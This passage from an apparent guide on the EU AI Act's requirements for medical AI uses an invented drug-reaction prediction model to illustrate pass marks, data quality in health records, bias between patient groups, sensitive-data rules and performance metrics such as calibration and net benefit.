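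The duty covers only risks that the provider can reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. A shortage of nurses to answer alerts is largely the hospital's responsibility, but the provider must still consider the context in which people will presumably use the system. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

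For the drug-reaction model, the worst hazard is that it misses a patient, who then stays on a blood thinner. Needless alerts are also a hazard because they take up pharmacists' time and lead staff to ignore the system. A foreseeable misuse would be skipping routine blood tests for everyone with a low score.

The team can derive its pass marks from these hazards. Suppose pharmacists currently review every patient over 75 who takes more than eight drugs, and old records show that this rule catches 70% of the patients who later have a reaction. If the model replaced the rule, a lower sensitivity would make patients worse off. The team adds a margin and sets the minimum sensitivity at 75%. Because chance affects any test, it requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach that figure.

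A model could achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging everyone, so the team also needs a limit on alerts. The pharmacists have time to review one patient in five, so the limit is 20% of admissions. For calibration, the team divides the number of observed reactions by the number predicted, and it wants the whole confidence interval for this ratio to lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Doctors weigh the predicted risk against the danger of stopping a drug, and a larger error could change their decision.

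The team sets the alert threshold at a predicted risk of 10%, and this choice involves a value judgement. At a risk of 10%, nine patients get a needless review for every patient who would have had a reaction, so the team is implying that one timely review is worth nine needless ones. Laux and colleagues do not want to leave this kind of decision to developers alone. The Act does not require the team to consult patients and ward staff about the threshold, but the team can do so and record their answers.

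### The test report

The team now tests the finished model on its 10,000 admissions, with these invented results:

| Criterion | Pass mark | Result (95% confidence interval) | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at the alert threshold | Interval above 75% | 415 of 500 reactions, 83% (79.5% to 86%) | Yes |
| Share of admissions with an alert | At most 20% | 1,900 of 10,000, 19% | Yes |
| Observed reactions divided by predicted, all patients | Interval within 0.8 to 1.2 | 500 / 525 = 0.95 (0.87 to 1.03) | Yes |
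| The same ratio, patients with an alert | Interval within 0.8 to 1.2 | 415 / 440 = 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02) | Yes |

The last row is necessary because errors in high and low risks can cancel out across all patients. If the team had required a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1, the estimate of 0.95 would have passed, but its interval would not have. The word "prior" in Article 9(8) is important because a team that waits until after the test to decide whether the estimate or the interval must meet the requirement can choose the result it prefers.

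The model has passed, but it still missed 85 of the 500 patients. Article 9(5) requires the provider to judge whether such residual risks are acceptable, for each hazard and overall. The article also sets an order for reducing risks. Better design comes first, so the team considers a lower alert threshold, but this would soon produce more alerts than the pharmacists can handle. Measures to control the risks that design cannot remove come second. For instance, pharmacists could continue to see every patient who takes two blood thinners, whatever the score. Information and training come last. The instructions can warn that about one reaction in six occurs in a patient without an alert.

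Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". Read literally, this would lead to absurd results, because it is technically feasible to reduce missed cases by flagging nearly everyone. Article 9(4) supports a less literal reading because it calls for an appropriate balance between measures. The MDR is clearer, requiring manufacturers to reduce risks only as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The European Parliament and Council have asked the Commission to issue guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how manufacturers can combine the two risk management processes under Article 9(10).

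The test report is the evidence for the fourth step. It should identify the model version, describe the test patients, and give every result, including failures. It also needs proof that the team set the criteria before the test, such as a dated entry in a version-control system, which records every change to a file. The team then copies the accuracy figures into the instructions for use. All this evidence comes from one hospital, so it is weak evidence of how the model would perform for the company's customers.

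### Which objectives the law states and which it implies

The same method works for the other articles, but some of the resulting objectives have a firmer legal basis than others. In the table, "explicit" means an article states the objective, if only in general terms, and "inferred" means the objective is a reasonable way to meet a broader duty.

| Article | Objective | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
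| 9 | The provider fixes metrics and pass marks before testing | Explicit | 9(8) |
| 9 | The provider has judged the remaining risks acceptable | Explicit | 9(5) |
| 10 | Data are relevant, representative and as complete and correct as possible | Explicit | 10(3) |
| 10 | The provider has looked for harmful bias and acted on it | Explicit | 10(2)(f) and (g) |
| 10 | No leakage distorts the test | Inferred | Testing data serve an "independent evaluation" under Article 3(32) |
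| 10 and 15 | The model performs well at other hospitals | Inferred | 10(4), on the setting of use, and 15(1) |
| 11 | Technical documentation is complete and current | Explicit | 11(1) |
| 11 | Others can reproduce the data set, the model and the results | Inferred | Documentation must "demonstrate" compliance |
| 12 | The system logs relevant events | Explicit | 12(1) and (2) |
| 13 | Instructions state performance and limitations | Explicit | 13(3) |
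| 13 and 14 | Staff can see why a patient's predicted risk is high | Inferred | 13(3)(b) covers explanatory information only "where applicable" |
| 14 | Staff can understand, disregard and override the output | Explicit | 14(4) |
| 15 | Accuracy is appropriate and declared | Explicit | 15(1) and (3) |
| 15 | Risk estimates have good discrimination and calibration | Inferred | The usual meaning of accuracy for a predicted probability |
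| 15 | Performance stays consistent over time | Explicit | 15(1) |
| 15 | The system withstands faults and attacks | Explicit | 15(4) and (5) |

The inferences are not equally strong. Leakage defeats the purpose of testing data as the Act defines it, so a provider could hardly defend a test with leakage. The case for calibration is nearly as strong, at least for a model that shows doctors a percentage, because it is hard to call the model accurate if its percentages are wrong.

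The requirement for external validation is less certain. Article 10(4) requires data sets to reflect the geographical and clinical setting of use as far as the intended purpose requires. A provider could argue that training on data from its customers' hospitals meets this duty without a separate test elsewhere. Reproducibility has the weakest basis in the Act. An authority has less reason to believe a result that nobody can repeat, but no article requires a second run to give the same figures.

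### Comparison with FUTURE-AI

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi, Porras and colleagues, 2025) provides a more specific list for healthcare, with 30 recommendations that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on. FUTURE stands for six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Some recommendations apply to all six.

Most of the principles have a counterpart in the Act. Fairness corresponds to the rules on bias in Article 10, and traceability to the duties on risk management, documentation and logs. Usability overlaps with human oversight, and robustness with Article 15. The exception is universality, under which Lekadir and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate a tool on external data and then check it again at each site that uses it, which the Act at most implies. They also recommend evaluating clinical utility, which Articles 8 to 15 leave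 out. The Act covers attacks, such as the manipulation of training data, in more detail than they do.

*FUTURE-AI* has no legal force and does not supply the missing numbers, but it could influence how notified bodies interpret the Act. A consensus of this size is fair evidence of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in Article 8, so a provider who has skipped external validation might need a good reason. It is weaker evidence that the recommendations work, because it records expert opinion rather than patient outcomes.

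### Harmonised standards so far

Harmonised standards could do part of this translation. The only one so far is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The European Parliament's briefing dates its publication to October, but this appears to be the date of the citation.

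EN 18286 applies to all sectors and supports the quality management duty in Article 17. It can require a provider to have a procedure for testing accuracy, but it does not specify how accurate a drug-reaction model must be. According to the briefing, the other standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, so providers had no cited standard devoted to data quality, accuracy or human oversight.

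Medical device manufacturers may eventually get standards that combine the Act's requirements with those of the MDR. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council call on the Commission to request such standards, for the MDR and other product laws, without undue delay. The combined standards are to build on the Act's harmonised standards, most of which do not exist yet, so they will probably arrive even later.

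Even a finished standard on accuracy is unlikely to contain a pass mark for drug-reaction models, since the general standards must apply to every kind of high-risk system. It will more likely set rules for how providers choose metrics and justify their pass marks. Where no harmonised standard covers a requirement, Article 17(1)(e) obliges the provider to set out in its quality management system how it will meet that requirement by other means. One way to do this is to write down the steps that link each duty to its evidence, as in the drug-reaction example.

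## Data quality, representativeness and bias in health records

Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. All four criteria depend on the system's intended purpose. *A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records* similarly defines data quality as the degree to which data meet the requirements of their intended use.

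Good billing data can therefore be poor data for prediction, as with diagnosis codes that arrive only after discharge.

### The four criteria applied to health records

Data are relevant if they describe the patients, inputs and outcome in the model's intended purpose. For the invented hospital's drug-reaction model, this rules out inputs that do not exist at hour 24, and perhaps admissions from before doctors switched to newer blood thinners. Data protection law is stricter. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, note that engineers often judge relevance by how well a variable predicts, whereas the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. A patient's home address might improve the model slightly, but the team would still have to justify using it.

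Data are representative if they resemble the patients for whom the provider intends the model. Article 10(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text, also requires them to reflect the setting of use, so the type of hospital matters. According to *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, first-line care mostly screens for and rules out severe conditions, so its laboratory data contain many normal values from a limited set of tests. Specialists in academic hospitals order a wider range of tests and get more abnormal results. A model trained only on a university hospital's records may therefore perform poorly in a district hospital.

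The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently" representative data, but the team can at least compare its data with the intended patients by age, sex, kidney function and ward, and explain any large differences. But if 1% of the hospital's patients are on dialysis, a data set with the same proportion may still contain too few dialysis patients to show how well the model works for them. Article 10(3) lets providers meet the criteria through a combination of data sets, so the team could add dialysis patients from another hospital.

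The Commission's 2021 proposal required data sets to be complete and free of errors, which no hospital could have achieved. The final text requires this only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the intended purpose. Recital 67 extends the criteria to labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict. Errors in labels are often harder to notice than an impossible blood pressure reading.

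Correcting every error in the training data can make a model worse. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, advise against corrections that software cannot repeat on live data. If researchers clean the training data by hand, the model learns from corrected values but receives uncorrected ones on the ward. A provider could defend leaving such errors in place because Article 10 measures quality against the intended purpose, but the provider should document the reason.

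Completeness concerns patients and variables as well as individual values. It cannot require a value in every cell, since doctors have good reasons not to order every test for every patient. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* notes that missing values often outnumber observed ones. Recital 67 says the completeness requirement should not prevent providers from using privacy-preserving techniques. These techniques can still remove information. For example, shifting each patient's dates to hide their identity may make it impossible to calculate how full a ward was.

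### How health records mislead

Sicker patients have fuller records because doctors tend to test the patients they are worried about. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia at an academic medical centre and two affiliated hospitals. Patients in class 4 of a standard anaesthetic risk scale, who have a life-threatening disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many with medication orders as the healthy patients in class 1. A team that keeps only patients with plenty of data therefore studies a sicker group than it intended.

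Hospitals usually draw routine blood samples early in the morning, so a sample taken at another hour may mean that somebody was concerned about the patient. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the hour of an order sometimes predicts death better than the test result does. It also describes how researchers first attributed a daily pattern in critically ill patients' glucose levels to the body clock, before later work showed that more frequent sampling of sicker patients explained at least part of it. A model that learns such patterns can score well in evaluations while giving doctors little information beyond the fact that they were already concerned.

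Billing influences how diagnoses are coded. Albu and colleagues warn that coders may leave out diagnoses, overstate them, or enter conditions that doctors considered but never confirmed. Emergency patients may get a code only for the complaint that brought them in, while inpatients also get codes for their chronic diseases. The same person can therefore look healthier in emergency data than in inpatient data.

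The team can read charts to estimate how many outcomes the codes miss. Suppose that 5% of admissions have a recorded drug reaction, and pharmacists read 200 randomly chosen charts from the other 95%. If they find four unrecorded reactions, the true rate is about 7%, and the records miss more than a quarter of all reactions. This estimate is rough because it depends on only four cases, but it would be enough to make the team reconsider its outcome definition. Article 10(2)(d) requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure, such as that an antidote order indicates a bleed.

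Many patients receive care in more than one place, which leaves gaps in each institution's records, such as the bleeds after discharge that the invented hospital does not record. If these patients come mostly from one district, the model underestimates the risk for people there. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* lists age, sex, socioeconomic status and access to care among the factors that affect how complete a patient's data are, so these gaps probably affect some groups more than others.

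Some outcomes reach the record late. If the team extracts its data on 31 December, many December admissions will seem free of reactions only because nobody has coded the reactions yet. The team can avoid this by ending the study period a few months before the extraction.

Staffing and ward routines also affect what is recorded. Nurses may record less at weekends. Staff may check for delirium consistently after surgery but only occasionally in other patients, which makes delirium look more typical of surgical wards than it is. Length of survival also distorts the data. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that patients who live longer contribute more laboratory sequences. The study limited the number of sequences per patient, which partly corrects the imbalance.

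A model can also distort the data later used to retrain it. Article 10(2)(f) emphasises such feedback loops. If pharmacists review the patients with an alert and prevent some reactions, those patients will have fewer reactions in next year's records. A model retrained on these records would underestimate the risk for patients who need a review. To account for this, the team needs a record of who had a review and what the pharmacists changed.

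### Checks and repairs during extraction

Albu and colleagues describe more than 40 problems in extracting and preparing records, with a recommendation for each. They draw on published studies and their own extractions, including one for a project at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium to predict bloodstream infections related to central venous catheters. The table gives a selection.

| Stage | Problem | Check or repair |
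|---|---|---|
| Selecting patients | Test patients and duplicate admissions | Exclude known test identifiers and search for duplicates |
| Selecting patients | A misspelt item name, or a ward with its own software, hides eligible patients | Extract all admissions if ethical approval allows, then select patients together with clinicians |
| Defining the outcome | Diagnosis codes are unreliable and carry no time | Apply a clinical definition to dated results and compare it with the codes |
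| Building the inputs | A ward adopted the software later than others | Plot how often each ward recorded each variable over time |
| Building the inputs | Staff enter an observation hours after making it | Find out what each timestamp means, and use the time at which the value became available |
| Cleaning | A value is physically impossible | Treat it as missing, using a fixed rule |
| Cleaning | A laboratory reports ">7650" because the test cannot measure higher values | Keep 7650 as a number, since it is more informative than a gap |
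| Cleaning | Age is missing for 30% of patients | Look for a fault in linking the tables, because hospitals know nearly every patient's age |

Laboratory results need two timestamps, one for sampling and one for the result. A positive blood culture reflects the patient's state when the sample was drawn, but the result often reaches the system more than a day later. Albu and colleagues therefore recommend using the result time for the model's inputs and the sampling time for the outcome. Using the sampling time for inputs would train the model on results that were not yet available at the time of prediction, which is a form of leakage.

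This work can take a whole team up to three months, according to an estimate that Albu and colleagues cite. Their list is less helpful for deciding where to spend that time, because they did not measure how much each problem affects the finished model. They note that researchers, including themselves, usually repair problems without checking this effect. For the most doubtful decisions, a team can check it by training the model with and without the repair and comparing the results.

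### Missing values

How to handle a missing value depends on why it is missing. Statisticians call values "missing completely at random" if the gaps have nothing to do with the patients, for instance when a laboratory server fails for a day. Values are "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on recorded information, for instance if doctors tested creatinine more often in older patients but otherwise chose whom to test by chance. A value is "missing not at random" if, for instance, a doctor skips the test because the patient looks well and nothing else in the record reflects that impression.

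Health records contain many gaps of this last kind. The recorded data alone cannot show how many, because finding out would require the missing values. Every method for handling missing data therefore relies on an assumption that the team cannot fully test.

| Method | Assumption | Main weakness in a prediction model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop patients with gaps | Usually that values are missing completely at random | Selects sicker patients, and gives no estimate for a new patient with a gap |
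| Insert the average | Patients without the test resemble the average tested patient | Makes healthy patients look sicker than they are |
| Estimate the value from other variables, once or several times (multiple imputation) | Values are missing at random | Needs a stored estimation model that works on the ward without knowing the outcome |
| Add a column that marks the gap | Doctors will keep ordering tests for the same reasons | Fails when ordering habits change |

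Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with different plausible values, and the spread of the results shows how much uncertainty the gaps cause. The team can then test the assumptions behind the imputation by changing the imputed values. For example, because untested patients may have healthier kidneys, the team might lower every imputed creatinine value by 10% and check whether the model still meets its pass marks.

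Marking which values are missing often improves predictions, because it captures the doctor's judgement about which tests to order. But the model then depends on local testing habits. If the hospital started testing creatinine in every new patient, a marker for missing creatinine would no longer reflect that judgement. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* used data only from the United States and lists as a limitation that test ordering may vary with a country's resources and culture.

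Providers can measure a model's dependence on testing patterns. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separately trained model to fill the gaps in 39 laboratory measurements and ran control analyses to quantify how much the pattern of testing contributed to the predictions. A provider that runs such analyses can tell hospitals how much a change in testing routines might affect the predictions.

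### The METRIC framework

Developers who want a checklist for medical data can use METRIC. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reviews 120 studies that met its criteria, out of 5,408 found by searching three databases in April 2024 and following up references. These 120 studies used 461 different terms for aspects of data quality, which Schwabe and colleagues grouped into 15 dimensions in five clusters. The examples in the table are for the drug-reaction model.

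| Cluster | Dimensions | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement process | Device error, human-induced error, completeness, source credibility | Nurses round blood pressure readings |
| Timeliness | Timeliness | The records predate the newer blood thinners |
| Representativeness | Variety, depth of data, target class balance | Few dialysis patients had a reaction |
| Informativeness | Understandability, redundancy, informative missingness, feature importance | A doctor's note is too ambiguous to show whether the patient had a reaction |
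| Consistency | Rule-based consistency, logical consistency, distribution consistency | A 50-year-old has the admission type "newborn" |

METRIC covers more of Article 10 than older frameworks for health records. Schwabe and colleagues found that those frameworks often concentrate on individual patients' data and ignore representativeness. They also warn against assuming that cleaner training data are always better, because a model may perform poorly on a ward where measurements contain more random error than its training data.

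The framework covers what developers should examine but not how to measure it or what result is good enough. It also leaves out documentation, security and privacy, which Schwabe and colleagues treat as prerequisites.

### What practitioners do

Wang and colleagues surveyed people who build machine-learning products in the EU. They recruited participants in November 2024 through professional contacts at more than 50 organisations and through online communities, and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 250 people who started, 185 in 24 EU countries gave usable answers. These respondents worked in many industries and included engineers, managers and data labellers.

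Filling in missing values was the most common activity (66% of respondents, 95% confidence interval 59% to 72%). Half of the respondents (43% to 57%) checked data for accuracy and reliability. When asked about problems, 43% mentioned missing critical values, 41% a lack of documentation and 30% biased data. The most common reason for working on data quality was its effect on model performance (68%).

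Respondents who took steps to represent groups fairly were more likely to report bias as an unsolved problem (correlation 0.58). Wang and colleagues think this is more likely because teams take these steps where bias is already visible or hard to remove than because the steps fail. Their explanation is plausible, but a survey at a single point in time cannot confirm it.

Contact with lawyers seems to increase familiarity with data regulation. Respondents who worked with a legal team were familiar with 3.81 regulatory aspects of personal data on average, compared with 1.94 for the others. The difference may partly reflect employer size, since large companies have more lawyers.

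The survey gives a rough picture of practice across industries but little information about hospitals. People who answer a voluntary survey on data quality are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so actual practice may be worse than the results suggest. The survey also predates the Omnibus, and the paper's legal comparison cites Article 10(5), which no longer exists.

### Three kinds of bias between patient groups

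A pipeline is biased if it systematically works less well for one group of patients than for another. Article 10(2) requires providers to look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unequal treatment that EU law prohibits. Providers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The Act does not specify how to measure bias, and a model that looks fair on one metric can look unfair on another.

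- Error rates are unequal if the model misses a larger share of reactions in one group, or raises false alerts for a larger share of that group's patients who have no reaction.
- Calibration is unequal if the same predicted risk means different things. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, reactions might occur in 10% of men but 15% of women.
- The outcome label is biased if the recorded outcome departs from the real one more in one group than in another.

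Label bias is the hardest kind of bias to detect, because tests of error rates and calibration use the same labels. If the records miss half of all reactions among patients from one district, a model that predicts half the true risk for these patients will appear perfectly calibrated. To find the problem, the team needs other evidence, such as a chart review or records from neighbouring hospitals.

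The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals in the United States choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined it using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients.

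The bias came from the algorithm's label, which used healthcare costs as a substitute for health needs. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the resulting gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Working with the manufacturer, they then tried a label that combined costs with health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

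The figures apply to one algorithm in a country with unusual healthcare financing, but the mechanism can occur in Europe too. A readmission model, for instance, uses return to hospital as a sign of illness, so it underestimates the needs of people who find it hard to return. The case also shows that deleting a sensitive variable does not remove bias, because other variables and the label can carry it.

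### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

When two groups have different event rates, a model generally cannot be well calibrated in both and also have equal error rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a version of this that compares average predicted risks and so does not depend on an alert threshold.

Let p be the event rate in a group, x the average predicted risk of patients who have the event, and y the average predicted risk of those who do not. If the model is calibrated in the group, the average predicted risk over all its patients equals the event rate:

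p = p·x + (1 − p)·y

Solving for y gives:

y = (1 − x) · p / (1 − p)

Fairness in this sense requires x and y to be the same in both groups. But if p differs between the groups, the right-hand side differs too, unless x = 1. In that case y = 0 and the model predicts every outcome with certainty, which no real clinical model does.

The same conflict appears in alerts. Suppose the 10,000 test admissions of the drug-reaction model divide by age as follows:

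| | Aged 75 or over | Under 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Reactions | 300 (10%) | 200 (2.9%) |
| Reactions with an alert | 249 (83%) | 166 (83%) |
| Alerts | 1,140 | 760 |
| Alerts followed by a reaction | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| False alerts among patients without a reaction | 891 of 2,700 (33%) | 594 of 6,800 (8.7%) |

The model finds the same share of reactions in both groups, and its alerts are equally likely to be correct in both. Yet an older patient without a reaction is almost four times as likely to get a false alert as a younger one. The team could equalise the false alert rates by raising the threshold for older patients, but the model would then miss more of their reactions. Lowering the threshold for younger patients instead would produce more alerts than the pharmacists can handle.

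The team therefore has to decide which inequality does more harm. In this example, a false alert leads to little more than a medication review, while a missed reaction can be fatal. It would make sense to require good calibration and a minimum sensitivity in every group, and to report false alerts without requiring them to be equal. The priorities would change if an alert led staff to stop a necessary drug automatically.

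### Small groups

Tests for bias often fail because the groups are small. Suppose 400 of the test admissions involve patients who needed an interpreter. Twenty of these patients had a reaction, and the model detected 12, so its sensitivity is 60%, well below the 83% for all patients. A 95% interval shows how far chance could explain this. The Wilson method, which Wang and colleagues also used in their survey, calculates it from the observed share q, the number of events n and z = 1.96:

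(q + z²/2n ± z·√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With q = 0.6 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. It lies below 83%, so the model probably works less well for these patients. But the true sensitivity could be anywhere from very poor to slightly above the team's minimum of 75%. If the team compared 20 groups, chance alone would probably make one of them look unusual.

Even if the model detected 83% of reactions in this group, the team would need about 115 reactions before the whole interval lay above 75%. If 5% of admissions involve a reaction, that means about 2,300 admissions instead of 400. The team could combine several years of data or add patients from other hospitals. If it can do neither, it should publish the figure with its interval and state in the instructions that the evidence for this group is weak. Leaving the group out of the report because it is small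 would hide the problem from hospitals that treat many such patients.

### Article 4a and the use of sensitive data

To find out whether a model works less well for an ethnic minority, a provider may need to know which patients belong to it. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of such "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) treats this as a clash between equal-treatment law and data protection law. Article 10(5) of the original Act allowed such use under certain conditions. The Omnibus replaced it with Article 4a, which keeps the conditions but applies to more organisations.

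Under Article 4a(1), providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use special categories of data as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias under Article 10. They must protect patients' fundamental rights, comply with the GDPR and meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect security and privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
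- Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality have access, and the provider controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

Age and sex are not special categories of data, so a comparison of men and women does not need Article 4a for those two variables. However, health records consist largely of special-category data, and Article 4a allows their use only for work on bias. The team needs another legal basis to train the model on them.

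Article 4a(2) extends the permission, under the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It does not require them to look for bias. The extension could make it easier to check for bias despite the ban on sharing the data. A hospital that uses the company's drug-reaction model could compare ethnic groups itself and send the company only the totals, if the groups are large enough to protect individual patients. A hospital with an exempt in-house model can also rely on Article 4a(2).

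Providers can rely on Article 4a before the high-risk rules apply, so that they can prepare for those rules (Recital 9 of the Omnibus). The duty to delete the data will make it harder to repeat the analysis later.

Permission to use sensitive data does not guarantee a fair model. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, notes that organisations could abuse such an exception and that techniques for making AI fair are still immature. A more basic obstacle is that many European hospitals do not record ethnic origin, and Article 4a does not require them to start. Developers using these hospitals' records may have to rely on rougher indicators, such as country of birth or the need for an interpreter.

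### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, should make it easier to access larger and more varied data. Recital 68 of the AI Act mentions it as a way to train AI on health data securely and with respect for privacy. Hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make them available for purposes that include training and testing AI. A developer will apply to a national health data access body and, if it gets a permit, analyse the data in a secure environment from which it can take only non-personal results. Most of these rules apply from 26 March 2029, which is too late for companies whose devices must meet the AI Act in August 2028.

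Data sets collected with public funding will also need a quality and utility label that covers their documentation, technical quality and coverage of the population, among other things. The label will help developers choose between data sets, but data with a good label may still not suit a particular model. Patients will have the right to opt out, and if some groups do so more often than others, the data will become less representative of them.

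## Whether the risk estimates are valid

A prediction model's estimates are valid if they are correct for the intended patients, at the intended moment and for the intended decision. Good data do not guarantee this. For the drug-reaction model, "correct" means that about one in five adults with a predicted risk of 20% at hour 24 will have a reaction within the next seven days. A single patient either has a reaction or does not, so a test can only check the estimates for groups of patients.

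Whether the estimates are valid also depends on the decision they are meant to inform, which is easy to overlook. In the invented hospital's old records, pharmacists used a rule to choose which patients to review, and those reviews presumably prevented some reactions. The model's estimates for these patients therefore reflect their risk with a review. The estimates may be valid if the hospital uses the model alongside the rule, but they will be too low for these patients if it replaces the rule with the model.

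Validity differs from three related ideas:

- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and a declaration of the metrics. A provider could declare a figure that is true but comes from the wrong moment, such as the day of discharge.
- Statistical fit is how closely a model's output matches the data used to train it. A flexible model can fit those data almost perfectly and still fail on new patients.
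- Clinical benefit means that patients fare better because staff use the model. A correct forecast of a reaction that nobody can prevent has no such benefit.

### Measures of performance

Suppose the hospital compares its team's model with a rival product on the same 10,000 test admissions, 500 of which involve a reaction. Both models raise an alert at a predicted risk of 10%.

| | Team's model | Rival model |
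|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,900 | 1,200 |
| Reactions with an alert (true positives, TP) | 415 | 300 |
| Reactions without an alert (false negatives, FN) | 85 | 200 |
| Alerts without a reaction (false positives, FP) | 1,485 | 900 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 25% |
| Net benefit | 0.025 | 0.020 |

Besides sensitivity, the table gives the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. For the rival model:

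sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN) = 300 / 500 = 60%

positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP) = 300 / 1,200 = 25%

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the event is. If reactions were half as common and the rival model's sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same, only about 14% of its alerts would be correct.

These two measures favour different models, since the rival misses more reactions but wastes less of the pharmacists' time. Net benefit combines both kinds of error, using the alert threshold t to weigh them:

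net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, each needless review has a weight of 0.1/0.9, so nine of them cancel out one reaction found. The rival's net benefit is 0.03 − 0.09 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.02, which is as good as finding 200 reactions among the 10,000 admissions with no needless reviews. The team's model does slightly better at 0.025. Flagging nobody scores zero, and flagging everyone scores 0.05 − 0.95 × (0.1/0.9), or about −0.056, so it would do more harm than good. Wards may weigh the errors differently, so analysts usually repeat the calculation over a range of thresholds, a method called decision curve analysis.

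Other measures do not need an alert threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(risk with event > risk without event) + ½ P(equal risks)

The test set contains 500 × 9,500 = 4.75 million such pairs. A model with an AUC of 0.85 puts about 4.04 million of them in the right order, while random guessing would correctly order about half. If a software fault halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, but doctors would see 10% instead of 20%.

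Calibration measures detect that fault. Analysts fit a second, very small regression to the test data, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The calibration slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, if a model with a slope of 0.7 is accurate at a predicted risk of 5%, a predicted 30% corresponds to a true risk of about 19%, and a predicted 1% to about 1.6%. To obtain the calibration intercept, analysts fix b at 1 and estimate a, which should be 0. A positive intercept means the predicted risks are too low overall.

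The Brier score captures both discrimination and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a reaction and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, but the score is hard to interpret when events are rare. In this test set, where 5% of patients had the event, assigning every patient a risk of 5% would give a score of 0.0475, so a model that scores 0.045 is only slightly better.

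Many studies report only the AUC. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2019 review of 71 studies that compared the two approaches. Of these, 56 did not report calibration, and only one assessed clinical utility.

For models that recalculate the risk during a hospital stay, the results also depend on whether analysts count stays or individual predictions. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested a model from Epic, an American supplier of record software, that produces a new score every 15 minutes. At the University of Michigan, 13% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. When they instead counted every score above the threshold, only 2% were followed by sepsis within four hours. A nurse deciding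 whether to check a patient immediately needs the lower figure.

### Overfitting and sample size

A model is overfitted if it has learned chance patterns in its training data. Suppose four training patients took a rare antifungal drug and three of them had a reaction. A flexible model might then predict a risk of about 75% for every future patient on that drug. Overfitted models perform better on their training data than on new patients, and their predictions tend to be too extreme, which lowers the calibration slope.

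More data reduce the problem, and the statistician Richard Riley and colleagues have worked out how many patients a developer needs. For logistic regression, one of their criteria is:

n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

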